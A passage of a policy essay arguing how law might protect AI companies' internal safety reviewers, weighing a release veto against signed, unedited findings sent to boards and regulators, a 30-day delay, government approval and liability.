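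An executive order adds to the uncertainty by directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a light national standard. By July 2026 the federal government hadn't challenged the laws in California or New York, though WSGR Data Advisor thought Illinois's law was more vulnerable because it requires audits.

The draft rule would let three parties sue: a public authority, a reviewer whose decision the company overrode or whose job it threatened, and the company's independent directors. Letting any member of the public sue would add more enforcers, but it would also let competitors sue to delay a rival's launch.

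### When the reserved decision is the whole business

The comparison with medicine is weakest at the release decision. A doctor who refuses to order an unnecessary scan might cost a clinic $1,000. If a new AI model would bring in $1 billion a month, a reviewer who holds it back for three months costs the company $3 billion, and may also affect its fundraising, contracts and whether its best researchers stay. Clinics make thousands of decisions a week and can absorb a few expensive ones, while an AI company may release only a handful of major models a year.

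A reviewer who controls releases controls much of the company. Executives would begin negotiating with the reviewer months before a release over what to build and how to train it. Investors could fairly object that the law had given control of their company to an employee they didn't choose and can't dismiss.

A veto is less than full control, since the reviewer couldn't set prices or order anyone to build a product. Investors have accepted a similar arrangement at OpenAI, where the nonprofit's committee can halt a release. But recent investors knew about it when they invested, and the committee's members are directors with a duty to a mission. A law that gave the same power to staff at every company would go much further.

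### Protecting the finding instead

A more modest law would protect what the reviewers conclude and leave the release to management. Auditing works this way. An auditor can't stop a company from making a bad investment, but the company may not rewrite the auditor's opinion of its accounts. For an AI model, the procedure could have five steps:

1. The lead reviewer writes and signs a finding on what the model can do, whether the safeguards are adequate and how confident the reviewers are.
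2. Managers may correct facts and add a reply, but they can't edit the finding.
3. The finding goes to the board and an outside authority at the same time.
4. Management decides whether to release the model.
5. If it goes against the finding, it publishes the disagreement and its reasons, leaving out only details that would help an attacker or reveal trade secrets.

California and New York already require part of this. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments before or at release, and they may not make materially false statements about such risks. But the company writes the summary and doesn't have to reveal whether its own reviewers disagreed. Requiring the summary to include the signed finding would be a small change to the law. With that requirement, outsiders would have known whether OpenAI's safety staff agreed that Astra's safeguards were good enough.

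Investors lose little under this version and learn something about the risks they are taking. It should also put less pressure on reviewers, because an unfavourable finding would embarrass the company without automatically stopping the launch. Some pressure would remain, since executives who want to avoid a public disagreement may choose an agreeable reviewer or ask for softer wording. The reviewer would therefore still need a secure job and a separate budget.

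The public would also have to react. Customers who want a more capable model may not care about a dissent, and a company could decide that a few days of bad press are worth $3 billion. If the harm would be irreversible, an explanation after the release is of little use. An unfavourable finding could therefore trigger an automatic delay of perhaps 30 days, during which the board, a regulator or a court could intervene. If none of them did, the decision would remain with management.

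### Government approval and liability

Some critics would skip internal protections altogether. They argue that even a reviewer whose job is secure still works among colleagues who want to launch. A government agency could instead approve models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration does with new drugs, and its officials would own no shares in the company. Alternatively, the law could make developers pay for the harm they cause. A chief executive who expected to pay for a disaster would have a commercial reason to be careful, so the company wouldn't need to shield safety decisions from commercial motives.

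Sharma thinks neither would be enough alone. Agencies can't match AI companies' salaries, their experts' knowledge quickly goes out of date, and the companies lobby them hard. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly recommends mandatory transparency over detailed rules that the technology would soon make obsolete. These are good reasons to keep particular tests out of a statute, but weaker reasons to oppose an approval agency that can update its own requirements. Governments could also pay the agency's experts more if they thought the danger serious enough.

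Liability won't make a company as careful as the danger warrants if the company could cause more harm than it can pay for. A company worth $200 billion that causes $1 trillion of harm can pay for at most a fifth of it. Victims of lesser harms may never learn that an AI system was responsible, or may be unable to prove how it failed.

Either approach would still need an internal firewall, because both rely on evidence from inside the company. Drug regulators mostly review trials that manufacturers run or pay for, and an AI agency would likewise depend heavily on developers' own tests. A court deciding whether a company was careless would want to know what the company's experts had told it. If a signed finding reached the agency unedited, the agency could make a better-informed decision about approval, and executives who ignored the finding would find it much harder to defend themselves in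 court. That legal risk would give companies a reason not to ask for a finding, so the law would have to forbid releasing a model without one.
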